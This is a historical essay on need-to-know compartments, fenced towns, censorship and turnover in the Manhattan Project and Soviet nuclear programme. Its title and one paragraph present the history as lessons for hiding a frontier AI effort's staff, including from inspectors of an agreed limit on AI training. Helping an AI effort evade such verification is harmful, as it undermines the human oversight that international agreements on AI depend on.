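# Compartmentalization and secrecy in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet closed cities, and what they imply for hiding the staff of a frontier AI effort

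## What the two atomic bomb programmes had to hide

The American Manhattan Project, with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Soviet Union began its own programme in 1943, enlarged it hurriedly after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, and tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Each programme probably employed around half a million people before it had a bomb. Both governments tried to keep the work secret from foreign powers and from most of their own citizens, including many of the people doing it. They usually did this with need-to-know rules, fenced towns, cover stories and censorship. How well these methods worked depended on what they had to hide, much of which followed from the physics.

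### Why a bomb needs factories

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei, and in the right material the reaction multiplies until it explodes. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain such a reaction, makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain it. The two are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by exploiting a mass difference of three neutrons, again and again, in very large plants. Uranium with an increased share of uranium-235 is called enriched uranium. The American plants ended up working in series. The first raised the share from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent, the next to 23 per cent, and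 the last to an average of 84 per cent, according to an encyclopedia article by the historian Alex Wellerstein, also titled *The Manhattan Project*.

Plutonium is the other route. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a nuclear reactor, it turns over a few days into plutonium-239, which fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate it from the used fuel, though at first a ton of uranium yielded only 225 grams.

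The difficulty with plutonium came later, in designing the bomb. An enriched uranium bomb could use a fairly simple design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of uranium into another to form a critical mass, the amount that will sustain a runaway reaction. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, found that plutonium from reactors contained a contaminant, plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons would start the reaction too early and waste most of the explosion. They turned to implosion, in which high explosives surround a ball of plutonium that is not dense enough to be critical. The explosives all detonate at the same instant and squeeze the plutonium to more than twice its original density, causing it to explode. Explosives engineers had scarcely any precedent for such precise timing.

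A bomb programme has to hide both its fuel production and its weapon design. Producing the fuel takes rivers, power stations and tens of thousands of workers, while the implosion design can be carried on paper or in someone's memory. Wellerstein writes in *Restricted Data* that "facts and plans both transmit easily and are concealed easily" (quoted in Shapin 2021, *Loose Talk*). Thousands of tons of ore, and the plants to process it, are hard to move or conceal.

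### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved a full production programme in 1942 and gave most of it to the Army Corps of Engineers, which named its new organisation the Manhattan Engineer District after the location of its first offices in New York. General Leslie Groves, who had been overseeing the construction of the Pentagon, took charge late that year. The Army kept control until January 1947, when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over.

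The Manhattan Project did most of its work at three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium and took 63 per cent of the money. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium and took about 21 per cent. Los Alamos, on a remote plateau in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. It is by far the most famous of the three, but it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the cost and had a little over 2,500 people at the end of the war. Wellerstein counts several hundred other, smaller locations, including a former playhouse in Dayton, Ohio, where the project produced polonium, a radioactive and highly toxic element, without the neighbours knowing. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, a little under 1 per cent of American spending on the war. It led to a test explosion in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and the plutonium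 bomb that struck Nagasaki three days later.

The Manhattan Project's peak workforce was much smaller than the total number of people who worked on it. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to find that the project had 125,310 active employees at its peak, in June 1944. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives approximately 130,000, and most popular accounts fall between the two. Turnover was high, averaging 20 per cent a month among construction crews at Hanford and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge. Workers fell ill, found other jobs, disliked the camps, or were dismissed for absenteeism. By the end of 1946 the project had made around 610,000 hires. For the period that matters here, up to August 1945, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it, or one American in every 250.

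That estimate is rough because it assumes a steady replacement rate of about 17 per cent a month across the whole project and may count rehired workers twice. The larger number is still the relevant one for secrecy, because someone who quit in 1943 after ten weeks of pouring concrete could still talk about it in 1944.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme started on 11 February 1943, in response to intelligence about nuclear weapons research abroad. It was centred on a new institute, Laboratory No. 2, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and stayed small for two and a half years. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) dates the expansion to 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when the Soviet leadership set up a Special Committee to solve the nuclear problem, chaired by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Nine days later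 the leadership created the First Main Directorate to run the work, with an almost unlimited call on people and materials.

Between 1945 and 1947 the Soviet government decided to build enrichment plants at two sites in the Urals, a plutonium complex at a third (now Ozersk), and a design centre at Sarov, east of Moscow. The first bomb came essentially from Ozersk and Sarov. It was a plutonium implosion bomb, copied from the American design that Soviet agents had obtained. In 1953 the programme passed to a new body with an uninformative name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. By the late 1980s the nuclear complex included some 150 institutes and facilities and employed over a million people. Its core was ten closed cities, fenced towns that appeared on no Soviet map and that Moscow did not officially acknowledge until 1992.

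No count of the people it took to make the first Soviet bomb is as solid as the American personnel report. Wellerstein mentions estimates of about 600,000 without giving a source. If that is roughly right, the Soviet programme drew on a similar share of the population to the American one, though he suspects that fewer of its workers could quit if they disliked the conditions.

The two governments had different things to hide. Until August 1945 the Americans could hope to conceal that anyone was building an atomic bomb. Once they had used two, no government could keep that secret. Many American scientists expected other countries to have the knowledge and resources for a bomb soon, perhaps within five years, so the existence of a Soviet programme would have surprised few of them. Beria's committee could still conceal where its plants were, how much they produced and how close the first test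 was, and the closed cities suited that narrower task.

### Secret from whom, and lost how

Shapin defines a secret as knowledge that certain people have and certain others are intended not to have. Saying that a project "was secret" therefore leaves open which knowledge was secret and who was meant to have it. A project can hide its existence, its purpose and the technical knowledge it produces (its content). Its location and progress should be treated separately, because either can become known without the rest. According to a local headmaster cited in Wellerstein's *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013), everyone in Santa Fe knew that some kind of scientific work was going on at Los Alamos but did not know what it was for.

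The table shows where the Manhattan Project stood just before Hiroshima. Its one-word entries are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Kept from | Existence | Location | Purpose | Progress | Technical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own workers | known | own site known | mostly held | mostly held | mostly held |
| American public | mostly held | known near the sites | mostly held | held | held |
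| Congress | partly lost | partly lost | mostly held, with rumours | held | held |
| Germany and Japan | apparently held | apparently held | apparently held | apparently held | apparently held |
| Britain (ally and partner) | shared | shared | shared | shared | shared in part |
| Soviet Union (ally with a rival intelligence service) | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |

Secrets can escape through leaks, espionage or inference. A leak is a careless or deliberate disclosure to someone not authorised to know, made on no foreign service's behalf. The project investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In espionage, an insider, called an agent, secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence service, which is how the bomb designs reached Moscow. In inference, an outsider works out the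 secret without anyone disclosing it, using indirect signs such as unusual purchases or a line of research that suddenly stops appearing in journals.

From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a secret was leaked or deduced. Early in 1945, seven prominent Indian scientists touring the United States on a cultural exchange asked to visit the uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee, which they were not supposed to know existed. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, recounts the alarm that followed as Groves's security officers tried to find out who had talked. The visitors, displeased by the treatment, said that nobody had and that any technical person could have deduced it. That may be true, but they might also have said it to protect an indiscreet host. The difference matters in practice because punishing employees who talk does not stop a physicist from deducing a plant's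 existence from a map of power lines.

### Three aims, and how they fared

*Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, distinguishes three aims of Manhattan Project security. The first was to stop the Axis powers from spying on the work, and the second was to stop wartime allies, above all the Soviet Union, from doing the same. The third was to keep Congress and the American public from discovering the project, and to keep the project's own scientists from knowing the whole of it.

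The Manhattan Project's secrecy was officially directed at the Axis. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, lists the reasons: to keep Germany and Japan ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons, to avoid prompting Germany to speed up its own work, to prevent espionage and sabotage, and to use the bomb with maximum surprise. Security succeeded against the Axis. There is no sign that Germany or Japan acted on any clue, even after a Cleveland newspaper described Los Alamos and named its scientific director in March 1944.

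German Army Ordnance reviewed the prospects for a bomb early in 1942 and judged one feasible in principle, but decided that it would take too long and cost too much to affect the war. Wellerstein argues in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* that Germany and Japan were not looking for a bomb programme because neither thought anyone could build a bomb in time. He attributes part of the secrecy's success to luck. That the secret was kept from them is therefore weak evidence of how well the security system would have worked if they had been looking.

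The Soviet Union was trying to find out about the American project. Groves wanted to keep as much knowledge as possible from "all other nations", which Wellerstein thinks included even Britain, whose scientists were working inside the project. The official history records that project leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and "even the Soviet Union" would sooner or later learn of the programme and try to spy on it. But the project needed scientists quickly. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," Groves recalled of the way he cleared people for work, and he knowingly accepted some whom a stricter officer would have rejected. Several Soviet agents got into well-placed positions. When President Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that America had a terrible new weapon, Stalin showed little interest, probably because he had known about it for longer than Truman had.

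Truman learned of the project so late because of the third aim. In March 1942 Roosevelt had asked for "absolute secrecy", and over the following years officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence. They had particular reason to fear Congress, because a congressman who learned of the bomb could cut off the money or force a public debate, while a German who learned of it probably could not stop it. Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been officially told. Others noticed the construction and the growing sums under the heading "Manhattan". In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that he had heard the scheme involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the material would destroy Berlin. He threatened to attack the budget and air the rumours unless someone let him in. Stimson refused,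 and Engel eventually backed down.

Engel's letter shows how close the secret came to being exposed. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington before Hiroshima. "Largely succeeded" is about right for this aim, because rumours spread but never led to a vote or a headline that could have stopped the work.

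Secrecy held better inside the project, at least about its purpose. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that they were helping to make an atomic weapon. Employing scientists was partly a way to control them. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush, who then directed American war research, overrode the Navy's refusal to clear the physicist Arthur Compton, whose politics it distrusted. Bush reasoned that because newspapers and journals had already speculated about uranium, a scientist who knew the subject was safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside and free to talk. He added that if a bomb came within reach, it might be wise to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" with background knowledge of the subject.

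The secrecy had to last less than three years from the time Groves took over. Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, and six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a technical and administrative history of the project. Some of the project's own physicists first learned from it what had gone on outside their speciality.

A frontier AI effort, meaning an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best capability of its time, could have two reasons to hide. A rival state that can see the effort and fears what it will produce may try to sabotage it, as the Manhattan Project's leaders feared the Axis would do to their plants. And if governments agreed to stop or limit this kind of training, a state that meant to cheat would have to conceal the work and its staff from everyone checking. In either case, the secret would have to withstand a determined search by a foreign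 intelligence service, like the Soviet one in the 1940s rather than the German one.

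## Need-to-know compartments

Secret projects usually control information with clearances, classifications and compartments together. A clearance is an official's decision to trust a person with secrets, made after investigators have looked into that person's past. A classification is a mark on a document, such as "Secret", that sets who may read it and how its holders must store it. A compartment is a group of people and documents that may not exchange information with the rest of the project without permission. Compartments enforce the need-to-know rule, under which people learn only what their own task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A fully cleared physicist may therefore have no right to read a document in the next office.

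American uranium research had all three from June 1940, when it came under the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that copied the Army and Navy's security rules. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army's main change was to use compartments much more widely. The civilians had applied them mostly to research groups, but under Groves they covered almost every activity, even the ordering of raw materials.

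### How Groves's system worked

The Manhattan District's regulations let a person see classified information only if their job required it, and only as much as the job required. Nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", as Groves put it, and he applied this to members of Congress as well as to officers. Managers were to divide employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job, and to forbid them to inspect or discuss other teams' work.

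Workers could talk about their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Engineers on different teams were therefore not supposed to settle a shared problem between themselves. The problem had to go up to someone responsible for both teams, and the answer had to come back down.

The District treated its contractors the same way. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants and distributed the pieces so that no recipient could see much of the whole. Its equipment orders barred firms from making and assembling an item at the same location. When the plants were ready to start, their managers split the orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily work out what the materials were for.

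Guards used badges to identify who was allowed where. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while leading scientists, who usually knew that the goal was a bomb, wore white. At Los Alamos's outlying test areas, guards admitted only people whose names and badge numbers were on a list.

Code names kept the materials' real names out of conversation and letters. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the introduction to William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006), held by the same museum. Plutonium was called "94", which is its atomic number, so any physicist would recognise it as the element two places beyond uranium. The name probably worked better against a clerk or a fellow passenger on a train.

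Exchanges between sites usually needed a written agreement. In June 1943 Groves drew one up with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists were developing the reactors that would make plutonium. Information could pass only if it would benefit the work at both laboratories. The agreement barred sharing information about production reactors, military weapons and development timetables. It named the people at each laboratory who could take part, and they had to use formal reports, secret letters or arranged meetings. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Anyone who needed something outside the agreement had to apply to the district engineer or to Groves.

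People could get around the compartments by traveling between sites, so Groves controlled travel too. According to the museum, he personally approved every trip between sites. He evidently delegated some of that power, because Los Alamos scientists got their permission from Oppenheimer and the laboratory's security office.

### What an operator and a physicist knew

Patricia Hansard went to work at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant in the summer of 1943, straight from high school. The plant enriched uranium with calutrons, machines that used magnets to bend beams of uranium-235 and uranium-238 along slightly different paths. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, about 10,000 young women operated the machines.

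Patricia Hansard's Interview, from 1965, describes the job. Hansard sat at a panel, turned knobs to keep the meters at set readings, and recorded some readings every half hour and others every hour. If she could not bring a meter back, she called a supervisor. She also put dry ice into pits in the vacuum room below. She had several badges because each building required its own. She knew the work was secret and essential to the war, and she had watched the operation in her building from beginning to end, but she did not know what it made until the radio announced the atomic bomb and its connection with Oak Ridge.

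The plant's managers tried to keep operators in that position. Another operator, Gladys Owens, remembered a man telling her training class that he could tell them how to do the job but not what they would be doing. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase* reports that as the uranium entering the machines became more enriched, engineers fitted the meters with shunts, which divert part of an electric current, so that the operators always aimed for the same reading. Operators therefore could not tell from their meters how enriched the uranium was.

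Officials also gave Y-12 workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. Several operators recalled colleagues who asked too many questions and then disappeared from their jobs. Some people still worked out what the product was for. One was a foreman, interviewed for the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project, who ran forty-eight calutrons with a crew of fifty women. He gradually learned the product's purpose before the war ended. It must have helped that he, like everyone in his Army unit, had a technical background.

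Richard Feynman was also young and junior. He had not finished his doctorate when Robert Wilson, a colleague at Princeton, recruited him by telling him the secret, which Wilson was not supposed to do. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that Wilson then sent him to Chicago to visit each group and learn its problem well enough to start work on it. When he returned, he could tell the Princeton group how much energy the bomb would release and what it would be like. At Los Alamos he led a small group of theorists and later the group that calculated the force of the explosion. He knew the bomb's purpose, the physics behind it and a good deal of its design. The rules should still have kept him from learning how the plants were engineered and when they would deliver their fuel.

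Hansard and Feynman both went through security clearance, and neither was important when they arrived. Feynman knew far more because his job required it.

### The Los Alamos exception

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists inside Los Alamos talk to one another, and in return accepted tight controls on what left the laboratory. Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's memorandum of 21 June 1943 as a compromise between the full exchange that most scientists wanted and Groves's compartments. Under the rules described in the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, anyone could see written material if having it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular items, and division leaders could recommend general access for any cleared person. The library kept a list of people with general access. Oppenheimer did not regulate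 conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke.

The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists heard about the progress and problems of the work as a whole. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the wider project. Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians or other support staff. Groves still banned discussion of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and of production schedules, though Los Alamos needed that information badly.

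The technical argument against compartments was stronger than the argument from morale, though morale was probably the easiest argument to put to a general. A manager can tell a calutron operator in advance everything she needs to know because someone has already designed the machine, but nobody could predict what the designers of a bomb would need to know. In 1944, neutron measurements ruled out a plutonium gun and made the explosives experts' work on implosion the laboratory's most urgent task. An official deciding a year earlier which groups needed those measurements would probably have left out the explosives experts.

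Oppenheimer saw the problem before the laboratory opened. In *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi* (1943), he invited the physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference at Los Alamos because earlier work had been "so highly compartmentalized" that the scientists would gain from a long and thorough discussion.

Los Alamos was, in effect, one large compartment. People inside shared information openly, while fences, guards and mail censors kept it from getting out. This arrangement depended on everyone inside being trustworthy, but at least two of the scientists were passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

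### Soviet compartments

The Soviet programme applied the same methods more strictly. Bukharin calls its compartments "near absolute" in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Materials and operations had different code names at different plants, and officials changed the names from time to time. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the names for natural uranium included lead, tar, phosphorus, bismuth, titanium, A-9 and BR-10. Highly enriched uranium was called "kremnil-1" or "moist kremnil".

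This system was better than "94" because someone who obtained papers from two plants could not easily tell that both concerned the same material. Lead and bismuth are also real substances with ordinary uses, so a reader might not notice that the document was in code.

The amount of plutonium produced was especially secret. Mikhail Gladyshev was chief of the shop that purified plutonium at Mayak, the plutonium complex in Ozersk. His workers put plutonium paste into a box and handed it to the next plant. They did not know how much the box held, and, in his words, "it was not recommended for us to know". Later, when he was chief engineer of the plant, only the director of the complex knew the production plans, and officials prepared each document in a single copy. Anyone who knows how much plutonium a country makes can estimate how many bombs it has, which is presumably also why Groves had kept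 production schedules out of the Los Alamos colloquium.

Soviet workers also had more to fear. An operator at Oak Ridge who asked questions might lose her job, whereas the people who made the Soviet bomb, according to Gladyshev, risked both their health and their freedom.

### Delay and danger

Many Manhattan Project scientists thought compartments were slowing work on the bomb. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to work on a chain reaction, told a congressional committee after the war that the project could have had its bomb eighteen months earlier. The relevant facts lay in different compartments, he said, so scientists "did not put two and two together" and failed to realise that they might produce enough uranium-235 for bombs.

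Nobody can test Szilard's figure of eighteen months, and he disliked the whole system. His example also suggests that Groves was not to blame. The government approved full production in 1942, so the failure Szilard described must have happened earlier, under the civilian committees' looser compartments. If he was right, even mild compartments can cause serious delays early on, when nobody yet knows which facts belong together.

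Other complaints were about the Army's rules themselves. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy meant attempting "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". Compton suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of compartments. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. British scientists who arrived late in 1942 thought compartments had already made efficient work impossible, and were surprised to hear that Groves planned more. James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, said after the war that the Army had to be unrelenting, but that the "stiff price" included wasted talent and lost time.

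Feynman describes one group's work before and after it learned what the work was for. The Army had assigned young soldiers with engineering ability to run IBM calculating machines at Los Alamos, without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to tell them the purpose. The soldiers began working at night and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months.

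That is nine times the earlier rate, but telling the soldiers what the work was for was not the only cause. Feynman had also replaced a manager who was so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colours. The soldiers might have thought of that under a better manager even without the explanation, but it is hard to improve a calculation without knowing what it is for.

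The danger was greatest at Oak Ridge. Staff there were practising the chemistry of enriched uranium and kept measuring it incorrectly, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos. The Army objected at first because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. On his visit, Segrè saw workers moving a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes.

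The Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once, so they concluded there was no risk. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons cause fission much more effectively. In water, Feynman says, perhaps a hundredth of the amount is enough to start a reaction that would kill people nearby. Los Alamos scientists considered this elementary, but nobody at the plant had heard it.

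Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found conditions there worse than Segrè had reported. In one place, many boxes stood across a wall from those Segrè had noticed. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plant.

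Feynman says the plant would have blown up if nobody had acted, but he told the story long afterwards, and to amuse. A reaction in a tank was more likely to release a deadly burst of radiation than to destroy a building. But the boxes on either side of the wall support his point about rules, because someone who knew only a limit for each room could have obeyed it and still created the danger.

The same physics applied to Gladyshev's boxes, since two containers of plutonium that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Workers who do not know how much they have packed cannot check for this danger. Gladyshev wrote that Soviet secrecy rules often endangered workers and "bordered on insanity".

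### Groves's reply, and his control of the project

Groves called compartments "the very heart of security" and argued that they also improved the work by making people "stick to their knitting", so he did not accept that he had traded efficiency for security. He said the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy its scientists' curiosity.

Evidence from Y-12 partly supports Groves's argument. The Department of Energy reports a contest in which the young operators ran the calutrons better than a group of scientists. When something went wrong, the operators told a supervisor, while the scientists kept adjusting the dials and trying to find the cause. The contest shows that routine work can go well without an explanation, but the operators may have done better because they were more patient or more practised, rather than because they knew less. Groves's argument does not apply to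 the soldiers at the IBM machines, whose work had plenty of room for improvement.

Compartments also gave Groves control by limiting what everyone else knew. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he was the only person who knew about the entire project, and his decisions set its pace, priorities and direction. The historian Stanley Goldberg writes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial, but as only one of the project's many parts.

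How Groves treated his superiors and people outside the project suggests that he valued this control, since "stick to their knitting" hardly explains it. In General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4, from the same oral history collection as the foreman's, he recalled a period when his engineers could not make the barrier, the porous filter that one of the enrichment plants depended on. He saw no reason to report this to his superior, and he would not have told Stimson, the Secretary of War, "anything about what really counted" either. He even thought that his superiors should not have given him so much freedom. The British found that American officials used compartments as a convenient excuse to withhold information from them. When the Army tried to decentralise its counterintelligence work at the end of 1943, Groves had the unit that covered his project moved under his own command.

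Security and control are hard to separate because the same rule usually serves both. Keeping production schedules from the scientists at Los Alamos denied them to any spy there, but also made the schedules harder for the scientists to question. Atomic Archive's history credits secrecy with letting Groves make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics, a useful freedom when he was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes. Because compartments also gave him this freedom, his strong insistence on them is not by itself good evidence that security required them all.

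### How many people can reveal the whole

An example with invented numbers shows the security benefit. Suppose a project employs 5,000 people in ten divisions of about 500. Nine divisions build and run the plants, and one is a design laboratory with 200 scientists. "The whole" means the project's purpose, its working design and its progress.

| Arrangement | People who can reveal the whole |
|---|---|
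| No compartments | 5,000 |
| Strict compartments everywhere; only the director and ten division heads know the whole | 11 |
| The same, except that the laboratory's 200 scientists share information freely | 211 |

Strict compartments reduce the number of people who know the whole project by more than 99 per cent, from 5,000 to 11. They are especially useful when staff turnover is high, as it was among the builders at Hanford and Oak Ridge, because each person who leaves knows only a fragment. Opening the laboratory, so that its scientists also know the whole project, raises the number to 211, which is still far below 5,000. About 95 per cent of those people are laboratory scientists. Hiring another 5,000 plant workers in ten new divisions would then add only ten people who need to know, while doubling the number of scientists would add 200.

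The table leaves out two things. Even with compartments, all 5,000 people can reveal that a secret project exists and where they work. A foreign intelligence service can also piece together the whole project from several people who each know part of it, so compartments may only raise the number of agents it needs. Szilard thought that "significant matters gradually leak through" compartments anyway.

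The director could try to bring the number back down by dividing the laboratory as well, but some design tasks require knowing nearly the whole design. Feynman's group could not calculate the force of an explosion without knowing what the bomb was made of, how the parts were arranged and how the explosives would compress them. A strict need-to-know rule would still have given the group all of that. Wellerstein guesses that about 1 per cent of Manhattan Project employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon. That comes to some 1,250 people at the peak, or nearly 5,000 if the guess applies to everyone who worked on the project before Hiroshima.

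## Secret towns and closed cities

Besides compartmentalizing what its staff know, a government can limit whom they meet by housing them in a remote, fenced town. They then have few chances to talk to outsiders, whether carelessly or on behalf of a foreign service. A stranger who comes looking is also easier to notice in ranch country than in a city. Isolation matters most where compartments are weak. They were weak inside Los Alamos, so the fence, guards and censors had to provide much of the protection that need-to-know rules provided at Oak Ridge.

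Isolation is also expensive. People who cannot leave a town need houses, schools, shops and a hospital there, and other people have to build and run them. A secret town therefore holds many more people than the secret work requires.

### Los Alamos

In the autumn of 1942 the Army considered five places in New Mexico for its weapons laboratory. Isolation was perhaps the first requirement, according to *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973), an official account of the nonscientific side of Los Alamos. The Army also wanted a site far from any coast, with few people living within 100 miles, land for testing explosives, and a climate that allowed outdoor work in winter. The engineers who surveyed Jemez Springs, one of the five, made no recommendation because nobody had told them what the site was for.

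Groves chose the Los Alamos Ranch School, which stood on a mesa about 16 miles from the nearest town. The mesa's steep sides made the entrance easy to control. The government already owned most of the 54,000 acres it needed, and the first arrivals could live in the school's buildings.

A woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high, topped with barbed wire, surrounded the Technical Area, where the laboratories were. A similar fence surrounded the whole community, and military police guarded the gates in both. Engineers fitted the inner fence with a vibration alarm, but strong winds kept setting it off, and the guards stopped using it after January 1945. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guarding science* retells Feynman's story of repeatedly leaving through the gate and coming back through a hole he had found in the outer fence, until the sergeant realised that Feynman kept coming out without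 going in.

All of Los Alamos shared one mailing address, PO Box 1663 in Santa Fe, and even the children wore identification badges, according to the National Park Service's *Los Alamos*. After the post office apparently opened a few letters by mistake, residents began to suspect that the Army was secretly reading their mail. Truslow reports that Groves ordered an investigation, which found no censorship. But since the question had come up, officials decided that censorship would be useful, and Oppenheimer approved it. From December 1943 until shortly after the war, censors read all private letters to and from the town. McClenahan, in *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*, notes that Groves later maintained that the scientists had asked for it. Both accounts could be true if some scientists preferred open censorship to the secret kind they suspected.

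Edward Wilder, a naval officer who made explosives at Los Alamos, described the mail censorship procedure in an appendix to Truslow's history. Residents posted their letters unsealed. The censor either sealed a letter and sent it on or returned it to the writer, so the recipient would see no sign of censorship. Security staff also listened to some long-distance telephone calls and reviewed every telegram.

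Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. After that, according to the Department of Energy, they could make trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque. Army intelligence men watched the surrounding towns. Employees could not receive visitors, and family members who lived off the site could not live within 40 miles of it.

Wilder broke this last rule for more than a year. As a junior officer he did not qualify for family housing, and his superiors told him his wife had to stay at least 100 miles away. She came anyway, with another officer's wife, and they lived at Bandelier, in a canyon close to the laboratory, until the end of August 1945. The two couples left the canyon every Sunday so that security men would not notice them. Wilder thought the project's officials tolerated this because hardly any tourists came to Bandelier. He wrote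 his account many years later, but he had little reason to invent a story about breaking the rules.

Many people passed through the gates every day. The population grew from about 1,500 in January 1943, most of them builders, to 5,675 at the end of 1944 and roughly 8,200 in 1945. Those totals include soldiers, construction workers and families, who far outnumbered the scientists. Officials considered the total so sensitive that they attempted no census until April 1946. Housing never caught up, so by March 1945 about 30 buses a day brought in labourers, mechanics and maids from up to 50 miles away. The maids included about 60 young Native American women, whose work freed the scientists' time and let more of their wives take jobs at the laboratory.

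Every evening these workers went home to the towns that security officers wanted the scientists to avoid. They could describe a guarded settlement full of academics, and perhaps the sound of explosions, but they could not explain how to make an implosion bomb. So isolation at Los Alamos mainly protected the technical content of the work, and did much less to hide the laboratory's existence.

### Oak Ridge and Hanford

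The two industrial sites also had fences and guards, but the Army could not choose them for isolation alone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford, WA*, the site that became Hanford had to have 25,000 gallons of water a minute and 100,000 kilowatts of power. The planners also wanted at least 190 square miles of secure land, 20 miles from any sizeable town and 10 miles from a major highway. Some of that distance was for safety. Engineers built Hanford's three reactors about six miles apart in case one had an accident.

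Clearing so much land created witnesses. The government took 400,000 acres at Hanford and had moved most of the 1,500 residents out by mid-July 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works*. At Oak Ridge it took 59,000 acres, including a seventh of Anderson County, and rerouted a state highway that had run through the middle. The Clinch River enclosed the site on three sides, and armed guards patrolled a fence on the fourth. Knoxville was 30 miles away, a distance the Tennessee Encyclopedia describes as a form of isolation. But the city supplied much of the labour, so its 110,000 people could hardly have failed to notice the project.

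Planners underestimated how large Oak Ridge would become. Y-12's *A brief overview of some historical details* (2013) gives the first estimate as 13,000 residents. The planners raised this to 42,000 and then 66,000, but the population peaked at 75,000 in May 1945, which made Oak Ridge the fifth largest town in Tennessee. The plants stood in separate valleys, away from the houses, so the work was far harder to see than the town.

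Hanford grew even faster. The Army and its contractor, DuPont, recruited nearly 100,000 workers between 1943 and 1945, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. About 50,000 people lived in the construction camp in July 1944. The plant operators lived in Richland, a more permanent town at the edge of the site that had housing for up to 17,500.

High turnover made this isolation much less effective. Hanford's builders had a turnover of 20 per cent a month. If all of them had been equally likely to leave, only about 7 per cent of those there at the start of a year would have remained at the end. New arrivals probably left soonest, so the true share was probably higher. Among Oak Ridge's plant operators, monthly turnover was only 6.6 per cent, according to Wellerstein, so on the same assumption of equal likelihood, 44 per cent would have remained after a year. Their lower turnover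 was fortunate for security, because operators saw much more of the process than builders did.

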